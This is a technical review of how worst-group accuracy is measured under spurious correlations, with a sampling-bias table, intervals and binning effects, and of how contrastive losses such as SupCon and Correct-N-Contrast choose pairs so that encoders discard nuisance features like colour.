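*Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy alongside accuracy on the examples where the shortcut agrees with the label. Comparing the two shows whether a method improved accuracy on the conflicting groups by lowering it on examples the classifier already got right. The paper calculates worst-group accuracy as the minimum over non-empty groups only. This is unavoidable, but the result doesn't show when a group has no test examples, so a report should list any missing groups.

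### Why the minimum comes out too low

A group's measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by chance, because the test set is a sample. The lowest measured accuracy may belong to a group that happened to score below its true accuracy, so on average it is lower than the true worst-group accuracy.

If a classifier's true accuracy is 90% in every group, and there are four groups of 50 test examples each, the expected value of the lowest measured group accuracy is 85.5%. The table lists this value for other cases.

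| Number of groups | 50 examples per group (%) | 500 examples per group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 85.5 | 88.6 |
| 8 | 83.7 | 88.1 |
| 16 | 82.0 | 87.6 |
| 64 | 79.0 | 86.7 |

Worst-group accuracies over different numbers of groups are therefore not comparable. The same classifier can score six or seven points lower when tested on 64 small groups than when tested on four.

The bias also depends on the classifier. It is largest when all groups have about the same accuracy, and small when one group is far below the rest, because that group is then nearly always the measured minimum. This can reverse a comparison. Suppose classifier A has a true accuracy of 90% in each of four groups, and classifier B has 87% in one group and 97% in the other three. A's true worst-group accuracy is three points higher, but with 50 test examples per group, the expected measured minimum is 85.5% for A and 86.9%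 for B.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined related measures that fairness researchers use to summarise differences between groups, such as the gap between the best and the worst group. They showed by proof or simulation that all the measures they had identified exaggerate the differences, most of all when some groups are small. The measured variance between groups exceeds the true variance, on average, by the mean of the groups' squared standard errors. In the example of four equal groups, the true variance is zero, but the expected measured variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.2 points. They propose subtracting an estimate of the excess. On a census income dataset, the uncorrected measures indicated statistically significant differences between groups, but the corrected one did not.

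The minimum has no equally simple correction, because its bias depends on how far apart the groups' true accuracies are, and these are unknown. Larger groups in the test set reduce this bias. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in their Waterbirds test data for this reason. For a text dataset they could not rebalance, they moved more of the examples into the validation and test sets.

### Intervals, group sizes and seeds

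The standard error of a group's accuracy is √(a_g(1 − a_g)/n_g), and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side. At an accuracy of 90%, that is ±8 points with 50 test examples, ±4 points with 200 and ±2 points with 900. For small groups, or accuracies near 0% or 100%, Wilson's interval is more reliable. With 45 correct out of 50, it runs from 79% to 96%.

Published differences are often no larger than these margins. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues compared two training methods whose worst-group accuracies were 83.3% and 88.9%, with standard errors of 2.8 and 2.3 points, which imply a worst group of about 180 test pictures. If the two results were independent, the difference of 5.6 points would be about one and a half standard errors, which is weak evidence that the second method is better. Because both methods classified the same pictures, counting the pictures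 that only one of them got right would give a sharper test. The standard errors of the average accuracies were 0.2 points, and a reader who saw only those would greatly overestimate the experiment's precision.

A confidence interval for the worst group's accuracy takes more care. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of patient groups, uses a stratified bootstrap, which draws 1,000 new samples from the test set with replacement, keeping each group's size fixed. It records the worst group's result in each sample and takes the middle 95% of those results as the interval. Lum and colleagues warn about naive use of the bootstrap for summaries of this kind. Resampling adds more noise to accuracies that are already noisy, so the interval is centred on the wrong value and contains the true value less often than it should.

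A cautious alternative is to divide the permitted 5% error by the number of groups, compute a one-sided lower confidence limit for each group at that stricter level, and take the lowest limit. If each of four groups has 45 of 50 examples right, the lower limit on worst-group accuracy is 77%. The method is valid for any number of groups, but the limit becomes loose when there are many. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) uses the bootstrap to set limits for many overlapping groups at once. A direct version of its method gives useless limits for all but the largest groups, because dividing by a group's estimated share of the data inflates the error when that share is small. The paper therefore treats groups below a certain size differently.

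The minimum group size depends on the size of the difference that matters. Fifty examples are enough to identify a group with 40% accuracy, but not to distinguish 88% from 92%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) discusses validation sets with only two examples in the minority group. A classifier that guesses between two classes would get both right a quarter of the time, so about five out of 20 settings of such a classifier would show perfect accuracy on that group. Lum and colleagues point out that small groups are often the ones at risk, so it is better to list each one with its count and interval, and say that the data are too few to judge it, than to leave it out.

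Worst-group accuracy also depends on chance during training. Two runs that differ only in their *seed*, the number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the examples, can have similar average accuracies but very different worst-group accuracies. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports one method with an average accuracy of 90.7 ± 0.7% on Waterbirds and a worst-group accuracy of 73.1 ± 7.1%, a spread ten times as large. ERM had the same average and a worst-group accuracy of 64.9 ± 1.5%.

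The spread over seeds does not include the sampling error that the standard error estimates. All runs normally share one test set, so an unlucky sample of waterbirds on land affects every run alike. Nadir and colleagues give no spread for their baseline because its fitting procedure returns the same classifier every time, but its 58.1% on Waterbirds still has a sampling error. A careful report therefore gives the accuracy and count for every group, the interval computed from the test set, and the spread over at least five seeds.

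When results from several seeds are combined, worst-group accuracy depends on whether the minimum is taken before or after averaging. Suppose two groups score 80% and 90% with one seed, and 90% and 80% with another. Taking the minimum in each run and then averaging gives 80%. Averaging each group first and then taking the minimum gives 85%. The first figure estimates how a single trained model will do on its worst group, which is what a developer who deploys one model needs to know. The second shows whether one particular group has low accuracy consistently across seeds. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), which measures errors in a different setting, takes the worst group within each run first and states that the result differs from the worst of the displayed group means. It also widens its intervals because repeated random splits of one dataset overlap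 and so are not independent.

### Estimating accuracy when labels are scarce

If a group has few labelled examples and collecting more is expensive, a statistical model can supply some of the missing information. *Model-based metrics* (2021) estimates a classifier's performance in subgroups of patients by fitting a model instead of relying on each subgroup's own data alone. This improved the estimates most for small subgroups. For subgroups with more than 500 patients, the results were similar to those from direct measurement.

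*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) presents SSME, a method that uses unlabelled examples as well as labelled ones. SSME estimates the probability of each label from the scores that several classifiers give an example, then measures performance against labels drawn from those estimates. On hospital data, it reduced the error in estimating subgroup performance by a factor of 5.3 for sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age, compared with using the labelled data alone. These figures are averages over subgroups, and SSME may do worse when the classifiers share a shortcut. If they all rely on the background, for example, they will agree on the wrong label for a waterbird on land.

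Worst-case performance can be measured even without named groups. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) estimates the highest average loss among all subpopulations that make up at least a chosen share of the data. The evaluator can also fix an acceptable loss and look for the smallest subpopulation size at which the model still meets it. The possible error of the estimate grows as the share shrinks. This makes shortcuts harder to find, because the groups that reveal them can be small. Waterbirds on land, for example, make up about 1% of the Waterbirds training data.

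A group may also have low accuracy because its pictures are harder. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) compares groups after reweighting them to a shared distribution of inputs or labels, to separate differences in the model's behaviour from differences in the mix of cases. This is simpler with synthetic tests, because a program can render each test digit in both colours or at every angle. All the groups for a given label then contain the same handwriting, so any difference in accuracy between them must come from colour or rotation.

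### How the choice of groups changes the answer

Colour in Colored MNIST has two values, but rotation angle is continuous, so the evaluator has to divide it into bins. Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate up to 60 degrees, then its accuracy falls by one point per degree to 69% at 90 degrees. The test set has 900 digits, with rotations spread evenly from 0 to 90 degrees.

| Width of each bin | Digits per bin | True accuracy in the worst bin (%) | Standard error (points) |
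|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 450 | 89.0 | 1.5 |
| 30° | 300 | 84.0 | 2.1 |
| 15° | 150 | 76.5 | 3.5 |
| 5° | 50 | 71.5 | 6.4 |

The same classifier's worst-bin accuracy ranges from 89% to 71.5%, depending on the width of the bins. Wide bins can hide a failure by averaging it with better results at nearby angles. Narrower bins reveal the failure, but they contain fewer test examples, so their accuracy estimates are noisier and the minimum across bins has a larger downward bias. Splitting the 5-degree bins further by the ten digits would leave five test examples per group. Lum and colleagues found the same problem in the census data, where many groups formed from race and ten-year age bands contain one person.

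It is sensible to set the bins before looking at any results, with an edge where the training angles end so that no bin mixes familiar and new angles, and to plot accuracy against angle as well. In the example, the 45-degree bin looks better than the 30-degree one only because it includes 15 degrees of familiar angles. It also makes sense to check that two papers use the same bins before comparing them.

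Leaving out an attribute raises the measured worst-group accuracy or leaves it unchanged, because each coarse group is a mixture of finer ones. In UrbanCars, country cars should be hardest to classify when both the background and the object are urban. Suppose a classifier is right on 40% of those cars and on 90% of country cars with an urban background and a country object. An evaluator who records only the background would combine the two kinds into one group, with an accuracy of 65% if they are equally common and 87.5% if 95% of the cars have a country object.

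A good score on the recorded groups does not show that a classifier does well on the others. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves a related result about training, that optimising the worst case over known groups does not directly control the error in an omitted group and can let it rise above ERM's. Such training can still help omitted groups if the recorded attributes are close substitutes for the missing one. Sagawa and colleagues trained a model on CelebA using lipstick in place of gender, plus four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. On the original four groups, its worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, against 86.7% for training with the correct attribute and 37.8% for ERM. They could measure this only because they had the correct attribute for the test set.

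Important groups may also not match any attribute the evaluator considered. Studies commonly find that models with higher accuracy in the original environment also have higher accuracy in a new one. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a search method called OODSelect to find coherent subsets of the new data in which the models with higher original accuracy did worse. An article from their department, MIT EECS, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of the patients at a second hospital, although their average there was high. Because OODSelect searches for subsets with this pattern, the result shows that such patients exist, but finding out what they have in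 common takes further work.

### Alternatives to the minimum

Worst-group accuracy can become useless for comparing methods when there are many groups. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) built image collections in which each of K classes appears in K artistic styles, giving K² groups. As K rose to 12 (144 groups), worst-group accuracy on some collections approached zero for most methods, although average accuracy remained fairly high. They propose the mean of the M lowest group accuracies, with M = 3 in their experiments. This mean is also biased downwards, but less than the minimum. In the example of four groups with a true accuracy of 90% and 50 test examples each, its expected value is 88.6%, compared with 85.5% for the minimum. Mussard and colleagues use it only to choose between settings and still report worst-group accuracy as the final result, which keeps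 their figures comparable with earlier work. With only four groups, the mean of the lowest three is close to an ordinary average and could hide a single failing group.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, use the mean accuracy over all G groups with equal weights, (1/G) Σ_g a_g. They call it adjusted accuracy, which is easily confused with the adjusted average of Sagawa and colleagues, which weights groups by their share of the training data. On Waterbirds, the background-only classifier has an adjusted accuracy of 50% and an adjusted average of 95%. Pan and colleagues wanted to calculate how changing the make-up of the training data would affect performance. The minimum accuracy over groups is hard to use for this because its slope jumps whenever a different group becomes the worst. The equal-weight mean changes smoothly,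 and in their experiments it led to similar decisions as the minimum about which data to add.

The equal-weight mean of the group accuracies can replace the worst group's accuracy in a report only when the mean is high. If the mean over G groups is m, the worst group's accuracy is at least 1 − G(1 − m). With four groups, a mean of 95% guarantees at least 80% for the worst group, but with a mean of 75% the worst group could be at 0%. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) gives an example using simulated tabular data. When two large groups made up 90% of the training data, the mean over four groups was about 66% and the worst group's accuracy was about 31%.

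All these measures assume that the distribution of examples within each group stays the same between training and use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) drops that assumption. A rare group may have so few training examples that they represent it badly, and future waterbirds on land may be other species in other forests. The paper's worst case allows the group shares to change freely and each group's own distribution to move a limited distance in the embedding space. This distance is proportional to 1/√n_g, where n_g is here the number of training examples in the group, so smaller groups may move further. Jo, Kim and Chae also built new versions of standard test sets in which the minority group differs between training and test, some of them just by dividing the existing pictures differently. Existing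 robust methods failed consistently on these versions. A developer can run a similar check by holding out some shades of red, or some species of waterbird, within a group.

Any guarantee about a classifier's error in an environment that nobody has sampled has to rest on assumptions. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) computes an upper limit on that error from data in several known environments and a causal diagram, which states which variables influence which others and which of these influences may differ in the new environment. The method searches over all the data-generating processes that fit both the data and the diagram, and returns the highest error that the classifier could have under any of them. In one of the paper's constructed examples, a classifier has errors of 1% and 4% in the two known environments but 49% in the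 new one, because it uses a variable whose link to the label breaks there. Another classifier has errors of 3% and 5% in the known environments and 4% in the new one, so choosing by the known environments alone would favour the first classifier. If the diagram wrongly treats a changing influence as fixed, the true error can exceed the upper limit.

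## The supervised contrastive loss and the choice of pairs

A contrastive loss trains an encoder by comparing pictures. Each picture serves in turn as the *anchor*. The loss falls when the anchor's embedding moves closer to those of its *positives*, the pictures it should resemble, and further from those of its *negatives*, the pictures it should differ from. The developer chooses the positives and negatives, and can use that choice to make the encoder less sensitive to a nuisance factor such as colour. For example, if a red 3 and a green 3 form a positive pair, the encoder can bring their embeddings together only by reducing the effect of colour.

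### The loss and its gradient

*Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard supervised contrastive loss, SupCon. Earlier contrastive losses for unlabelled pictures used one positive for each anchor, an altered copy of the same picture. SupCon also counts every other picture with the same label as a positive.

1. Alter each of the N pictures in a batch at random, twice, for example by cropping it. This gives 2N *views*.
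2. Pass each view through the encoder, then through a small *projection network* that outputs a shorter vector z, scaled to length 1.
3. Compute the loss on these vectors and update both networks.
4. After training, discard the projection network and fit a linear classifier to the frozen embeddings.

The loss for one anchor i is

L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p∈P(i)} log [ exp(s_ip/τ) / Σ_{a∈A(i)} exp(s_ia/τ) ]

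where

- A(i) is the set of all other views in the batch;
- P(i) is the set of those that share the anchor's label, and |P(i)| is their number;
- s_ia is the similarity z_i · z_a, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and lies between −1 and 1;
- τ is the *temperature*, a positive number that controls how much differences in similarity count.

The fraction compares one positive with everything else in the batch. It is close to 1 only if that positive is much more similar to the anchor than any other view is.

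To find how the loss acts on each pair, split the logarithm:

L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p∈P(i)} s_ip/τ + log Σ_{a∈A(i)} exp(s_ia/τ)

Write w_a for exp(s_ia/τ) divided by the sum over A(i), so that the weights w add up to 1. Differentiating with respect to each similarity gives

- for a positive p: (1/τ)(w_p − 1/|P(i)|)
- for a negative n: (1/τ) w_n

Training moves against the gradient, so a negative value pulls the pair together and a positive value pushes it apart. The values sum to zero because the weights sum to 1 and so do the terms 1/|P(i)|. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) derives the same balance for losses with a single positive.

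Khosla and colleagues also tried a version that averages over the positives inside the logarithm instead of outside it. It reached 67.4% accuracy on ImageNet, against 78.7% for the version above. Ordinary cross-entropy training reached 78.2% with the same type of network, so SupCon's advantage was small on a test without a deliberate shortcut.

### A worked example

Suppose an anchor has two positives and two negatives. One positive and one negative share the anchor's colour, and the other two do not. The temperature is 0.5.

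| Compared picture | Similarity | exp(s/τ) | Weight w | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, same colour | 0.9 | 6.05 | 0.431 | −0.139 |
| Positive, different colour | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.194 | −0.613 |
| Negative, same colour | 0.7 | 4.06 | 0.289 | +0.577 |
| Negative, different colour | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.087 | +0.174 |

The loss pulls the different-coloured positive about 4.4 times as hard as the same-coloured one, and pushes the same-coloured negative 3.3 times as hard as the different-coloured one. Both of the stronger forces act against colour, because colour puts the different-coloured positive too far from the anchor and the same-coloured negative too close to it.

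Scaling the vectors to length 1 strengthens the effect. Khosla and colleagues show that the scaling multiplies each pair's contribution to the update by √(1 − s²), where s is the pair's similarity. This factor is 0.44 at a similarity of 0.9 and 0.87 at 0.5, so the ratio between the two pulls rises from 4.4 to 8.8.

The temperature changes the picture considerably. The next table gives the gradients for the same four similarities.

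| Temperature | Positive, same colour | Positive, different colour | Negative, same colour | Negative, different colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.16 | −0.27 | +0.28 | +0.15 |
| 0.5 | −0.14 | −0.61 | +0.58 | +0.17 |
| 0.1 | +3.67 | −4.84 | +1.17 | +0.003 |

At a temperature of 0.1, nearly all the push on negatives falls on the closest one. The gradient on the same-coloured positive also changes sign, so the loss pushes that picture away although it has the right label. This happens because every positive also appears in the denominator. *Tuned Contrastive Learning* (2023) describes this as implicitly treating positives as negatives. *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a hidden condition in SupCon that no positive should be more similar to the anchor than any other. This condition is useful to a developer who wants to remove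 colour, because it requires the red and green positives to end up equally close to the anchor.

Some papers use a version without the condition, in which the denominator contains the negatives and only the positive that is in the numerator. With the similarities above and a temperature of 0.5, the pulls are 0.47 and 0.66, a ratio of 1.4 instead of 4.4. Anyone reusing code for "supervised contrastive loss" should check which denominator it uses.

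### Too few useful pairs

The loss pulls strongly on positives that differ in colour from the anchor, but this helps only if the batch contains some. If there are two colours and 95% of each class has its usual colour, 9.5% of same-class pairs differ in colour (2 × 0.95 × 0.05).

For an anchor in its class's usual colour, only 5% of positives differ from it in colour. Suppose the anchor has large, equal numbers of positives and negatives, with the four similarities and the temperature of 0.5 from the example. Each different-coloured positive still receives 3.8 times the pull of a same-coloured one, but the same-coloured positives are 19 times as numerous and receive 83% of the total pull. Negatives that differ from the anchor in both colour and class receive 85% of the push. An encoder can bring the same-coloured positives closer and move these negatives away by representing colour.

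Small batches make this worse. If a batch contains 16 pictures of a class, the probability that none has the unusual colour is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. In those batches, colour separates that class from pictures in the other colour, and no positive pair within the class penalises the use of colour.

Zhang and colleagues tested the standard choice of pairs, by class alone, on photographs. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 62.3%, no better than the 62.6% for ERM. On CelebA, it was 61.5%, compared with 47.7% for ERM, but a large gap remained. *Context-Enriched Contrastive Loss* (2025) also warns that SupCon's same-class positives can create shortcuts, and tests its alternative on BiasedMNIST, a set of digits whose background colour is strongly correlated with the label.

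### The pair rule of Correct-N-Contrast

Correct-N-Contrast (CNC), the method of Zhang and colleagues, changes which pairs enter the loss:

- positives have the anchor's class but a different value of the spurious attribute;
- negatives have the anchor's attribute value but a different class.

If the anchor is a cow on grass, the positives are cows on sand and the negatives are camels on grass. A model that compared these images by background alone would therefore place every negative closer to the anchor than any positive.

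The choice of pairs can determine whether an encoder lowers its loss by representing colour. For example, suppose an encoder represents only colour, so that two pictures have similarity 1 if their colours match and −1 if they do not. With one positive and one negative per anchor and a temperature of 0.5, its average loss is 0.27 when pairs are drawn at random by class from the 95% data. An encoder that maps every picture to the same point has a higher loss, 0.69. With CNC's pairs, the constant encoder's loss is still 0.69, but the colour encoder's loss is 4.02. An encoder that represents only the class has a loss of 0.02 with either choice of pairs.

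If the training pictures have no attribute labels, CNC uses the predictions of an ordinary ERM model as a substitute. For each batch, it draws an anchor, M positives and N negatives. It then swaps roles, using the first positive as a second anchor with positives and negatives of its own. The overall objective is

L = λ L_con + (1 − λ) L_cross

where L_con is the supervised contrastive loss on these pairs, L_cross is the average cross-entropy over the same pictures, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The contrastive loss updates the encoder, and the cross-entropy updates the encoder and the classifier head together. On coloured digits, worst-group accuracy stayed between 74.2% and 77.4% for values of λ from 0.4 to 0.9, and was 70.4% at 0.2.

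CNC has no projection network. In ordinary contrastive training, such a network lets the encoder keep details that the loss removes from z, such as colour or orientation, but here the encoder itself should discard them. Adding a projection network lowered CNC's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 88.5% to 82.4%. Standard SupCon implementations include this network, so applying one unchanged to a nuisance problem could lower worst-group accuracy by several points.

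### A bound on the gap between worst-group and average loss

Zhang and colleagues support the method with a theorem about the distances between groups in the embedding space. For a class y, take each pair of its groups, compute the average distance between a training embedding from one group and one from the other, and call the largest of these averages D(y). With probability at least 1 − δ,

L_worst(y) − L_avg(y) ≤ B C₁ D(y) + C₂ max_g √(8 log(|G_y|/δ) / n_g)

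L_worst(y) is the expected loss on the worst group of class y, and L_avg(y) is the expected loss on the whole class. |G_y| is the number of groups in the class and n_g the number of training examples in group g. The theorem assumes that

- the classifier head is linear, with a weight matrix of norm at most B;
- the loss changes by at most C₁ times the change in the head's output;
- the loss lies between 0 and C₂;
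- every group has at least one training example.

The proof first compares two groups on the training data. If two embeddings are a distance d apart, the head's outputs differ by at most B d and the losses by at most B C₁ d. Averaging over all pairs of pictures limits the difference between the groups' training losses to B C₁ D(y). Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to differ from its expected value, then extends this to new data and adds the second term. The average loss of the class is a weighted mean of its groups' losses, so the worst group's loss cannot exceed it by more than the largest difference between two groups' losses.

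The second term is large for the groups that matter most. For the 56 waterbirds on land, with two groups in the class and δ = 0.05, it is 0.73 C₂, nearly three quarters of the highest possible loss, even if the groups' embeddings coincide. For the 1,387 blond men in CelebA, it is 0.15 C₂. Hoeffding's inequality also requires the model to be chosen independently of the examples, but training fits the encoder to them. The bound could therefore be too optimistic for a trained network, particularly if the network has memorised a small group.

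The theorem limits the gap in loss between groups, but not the loss itself. For example, a constant embedding has D(y) = 0 but is useless for classification. A large D(y) does not prove that a gap exists, because the head's output may not depend on the direction in which the groups differ. D(y) measures distances between the embeddings that the head receives, but the contrastive loss is computed after they are scaled to length 1, so it does not control differences in their length.

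Zhang and colleagues tried minimising the distance directly instead of using the contrastive loss, and their results show that a smaller distance is not enough. On Waterbirds, the distance fell to about a third of CNC's and worst-group accuracy was almost the same (88.9% against 88.5%), but average accuracy dropped from 90.9% to 82.3%. On CelebA, both accuracies were lower than with CNC. The direct version has no negatives, so only the cross-entropy term separates the classes.

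### Results and ablations

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues compared CNC with other methods on four datasets, using three seeds. The coloured-digit dataset had five classes of two digits each, and 99.5% of its training images had their class's colour. CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not, and the attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity. JTT (Just Train Twice) trains a second model with extra copies of the examples that a first model gets wrong. Only Group DRO uses group labels in training. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

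| Method | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0 | 62.6 | 47.7 | 58.6 |
| JTT | 74.5 | 83.8 | 81.5 | 69.3 |
| CNC | 77.4 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | 78.5 | 89.9 | 88.9 | 69.8 |

CNC's worst-group accuracy averaged 3.6 points more than JTT's and 0.9 points less than Group DRO's. Zhang and colleagues put its gain on CelebA at 7.7 points, from 81.1% for the previous best method without group labels to 88.8%. However, their results table includes a stronger competitor, PGI, at 85.3%, which reduces the margin to 3.5 points. CNC's average accuracy was lower than ERM's, at 90.9% against 97.3% on Waterbirds and 81.7% against 92.1% on CivilComments.

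With true attribute labels, CNC scored 0.9 points more than Group DRO on average over the three image datasets. Most of that came from the coloured digits, where the difference was 2.1 points. The reported spreads there were 2.8 and 4.5 points, so the comparison does not establish which method is better. Label accuracy mattered more. When Zhang and colleagues replaced 1% of the attribute labels on the digits at random, CNC's worst-group accuracy fell from 80.6% to 76.5%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 61.3%.

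The ablations on the two photographic datasets separate the two halves of the pair rule.

| Positives | Negatives | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | Waterbirds, average (%) | CelebA, worst group (%) | CelebA, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | Different class | 62.3 | 96.8 | 61.5 | 90.4 |
| Same class, different attribute | Different class | 82.2 | 95.6 | 79.2 | 89.5 |
| Same class, different attribute | Same attribute | 86.1 | 93.6 | 75.0 | 88.2 |
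| Same class, different attribute | Different class, same attribute | 88.5 | 90.9 | 88.8 | 89.9 |

Changing only the positives gained 20 points on Waterbirds and 18 on CelebA. Also choosing negatives that share the anchor's attribute gained another 6 points on Waterbirds and 10 on CelebA. The third row shows why negatives must also differ from the anchor in class. Otherwise, some negatives share the anchor's class, and the loss pushes apart pictures that should be close.

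### Adding the attribute to the loss

Barbano and colleagues keep all the pairs and add a penalty instead. They describe when a contrastive loss can look successful while the embedding still depends on the nuisance. If every positive is closer to the anchor than every negative by some margin, the classes are well separated. But among both the positives and the negatives, samples in the anchor's colour may still be closer to it than those in another colour. For example, the positives could have similarities to the anchor of 0.9 in the same colour and 0.7 in another, and the negatives 0.2 and 0.0. Colour can then still be read from the embedding, and the separation may fail on data where colour is no longer linked to the label.

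Their penalty, FairKL, compares the distances from the anchor to same-coloured positives with the distances to different-coloured ones. Requiring every distance to be equal would be too strict, so it compares the two distributions. The simplest version requires equal means. The fuller version treats both as normal distributions, with means μ and μ′ and variances σ² and σ′², and penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

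½ [ (σ² + (μ − μ′)²)/σ′² − log(σ²/σ′²) − 1 ]

This penalty is zero only if the means and variances match. The same penalty applies to the negatives. The contrastive loss, or any other loss the developer combines with the penalty, separates the classes.

The primed values come from different-coloured positives, which are scarce for most anchors. With 16 pictures per class and 95% agreement, an anchor in the usual colour has on average fewer than one such positive per batch, and estimating a variance requires at least two. FairKL therefore needs either large batches or sampling that includes more of the rare groups. Barbano and colleagues also describe EnD, an earlier penalty from 2021 that brings together positives with different attributes and separates negatives with the same attribute. It therefore acts on the same pairs as CNC.

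### Unequal similarities for positives and negatives

Worst-group accuracy can fall late in training, even when the classification loss gives extra weight to the worst group. Kutsuna (2023), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Heterogeneous Similarity for Distribution Shifts*, added a contrastive loss to prevent this. The method replaces the cosine similarity c with

φ_κ(c) = (1 + c) / (1 + κ(1 − c)) − 1

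This equals c when κ = 0. A positive κ lowers the value at every angle between 0 and 180 degrees, and a negative κ raises it. Kutsuna uses a positive κ for positive pairs and a negative κ for negative pairs, and sets both with one number α between 0 and 0.5. For negative pairs, κ is −α. For positive pairs, κ is α/(1 − 2α), which makes the two curves symmetric at 90 degrees.

At α = 0.15, a positive with a cosine of 0.5 counts as having similarity 0.35, while a negative with the same cosine counts as 0.62. The loss therefore treats the two as equal only when the positive is closer to the anchor by a margin. Using the same κ for both had little effect in Kutsuna's experiments, so the benefit comes from using different values.

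The next table gives worst-group accuracy on CelebA at the end of training, averaged over five seeds. All rows use the Group DRO loss for classification, which requires group labels.

| Added contrastive loss | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| SupCon, temperature 1 | 65.0 |
| SupCon, temperature 0.1 | 43.6 |
| SupCon, temperature 10 | 76.8 |
| SupCon, temperature 1, ten times the weight | 76.1 |
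| SupCon with a fixed margin | 83.1 |
| Unequal similarities, α = 0.15 | 88.4 |

Worst-group accuracy fell during training without the new loss but held up with it. Kutsuna trained from random weights, used no other regularisation in the baseline and evaluated the last epoch. These choices help to explain why Group DRO alone scored 50.2% in Kutsuna's experiments and 88.9% in those of Zhang and colleagues. Stopping earlier might have recovered some of the difference.

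Other ways of limiting overfitting did almost as well. Averaged over two versions of the Group DRO loss and two learning-rate schedules, worst-group accuracy was 86.9% with unequal similarities and 85.0% with stochastic depth, which skips layers at random during training. Results on Camelyon17 were mixed. At α = 0.1, accuracy rose from 55.0% to 80.2% at one new hospital and from 52.9% to 63.4% at the other. A mild penalty on large weights did better at the second hospital, at 68.1%, although the spread across seeds was six to nine points. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from many camera locations, accuracy at new locations did not fall during training, and Kutsuna found that the method made little difference.

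### Class collapse

SupCon reaches its minimum when all training pictures of a class have the same embedding, a state called *class collapse*. This removes the nuisance variation, but also every other difference within the class, such as differences between waterbird species.

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, treat collapse as a fault because it hides subclasses that a later task may need. It also makes unlabelled groups harder to find, since a class that has collapsed to a single point contains no clusters to look for. They added a loss that spreads out the pictures within each class. To preserve detail, they also added an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input. Together these changes improved worst-group accuracy by an average of 4.7 points over three datasets.

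Spreading out pictures of the same class does not by itself determine what the embedding keeps. Chen and colleagues prove that their spreading loss, without further measures, does not change when pictures of the same class swap places in the embedding space. The loss can therefore be the same whether the embedding groups waterbirds by species or mixes the species. A developer who wants to keep shape but remove colour has to use the random alterations to distinguish the two. If the alterations change the colour of each view, two views of one picture have the same shape but different colours.

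Collapse on the training pictures does not guarantee collapse on new ones. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) studied a linear encoder on data with a class feature, a subclass feature and irrelevant features, using a related contrastive loss that is easier to analyse than SupCon. Every minimum of the loss collapses the classes in training, but at some minima a linear classifier can predict the subclass from the embeddings of new examples almost perfectly. At the minimum with the smallest weights, the classifier cannot do better than guessing.

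A network can also learn subclasses and then lose them during training. Xue and colleagues trained a network with SupCon on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using only the 20 broader categories as labels. The accuracy of a linear classifier for the 100 finer classes rose for about 200 epochs and then declined, while accuracy on the 20 categories never fell. They suspect that gradient descent's bias toward simpler solutions causes the decline, but have not proved it.

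The theory of Xue and colleagues assumes that every combination of class and subclass is equally common, so the subclass gives no information about the class. A colour that agrees with the label 95% of the time does give such information, so keeping it can help reduce the training loss. The theory therefore does not show that longer training with SupCon removes a spurious attribute.

### Feature suppression and mixed losses

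A common remedy for collapse is to add a self-supervised contrastive loss, in which the only positive is another view of the same picture. But the encoder can then tell a picture from all others using any feature that its two views share, including the background. *Feature suppression* occurs when such an easy, irrelevant feature keeps the encoder from learning the features that define the class.

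Xue and colleagues identify two causes in their linear model. The first is an embedding with too few dimensions, in which case the solution with the smallest weights keeps only the features that vary most between pictures. A larger embedding helps here. When they added random bits to pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, increasing the network's width from 4 to 128 raised class accuracy from 86.7% to 97.7%. The second cause is alterations that disturb the class feature more than the irrelevant one. A larger embedding does not help then, and the developer has to choose alterations that change the irrelevant feature. If that feature is colour, this means changing colours at random.

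Combining the two losses can avoid both faults. On CIFAR-100 with one random bit added, Xue and colleagues obtained the following accuracies.

| Loss | 100 finer classes (%) | 20 broader categories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 28.1 | 61.1 |
| Self-supervised | 34.1 | 52.3 |
| 80% supervised, 20% self-supervised | 35.7 | 63.9 |

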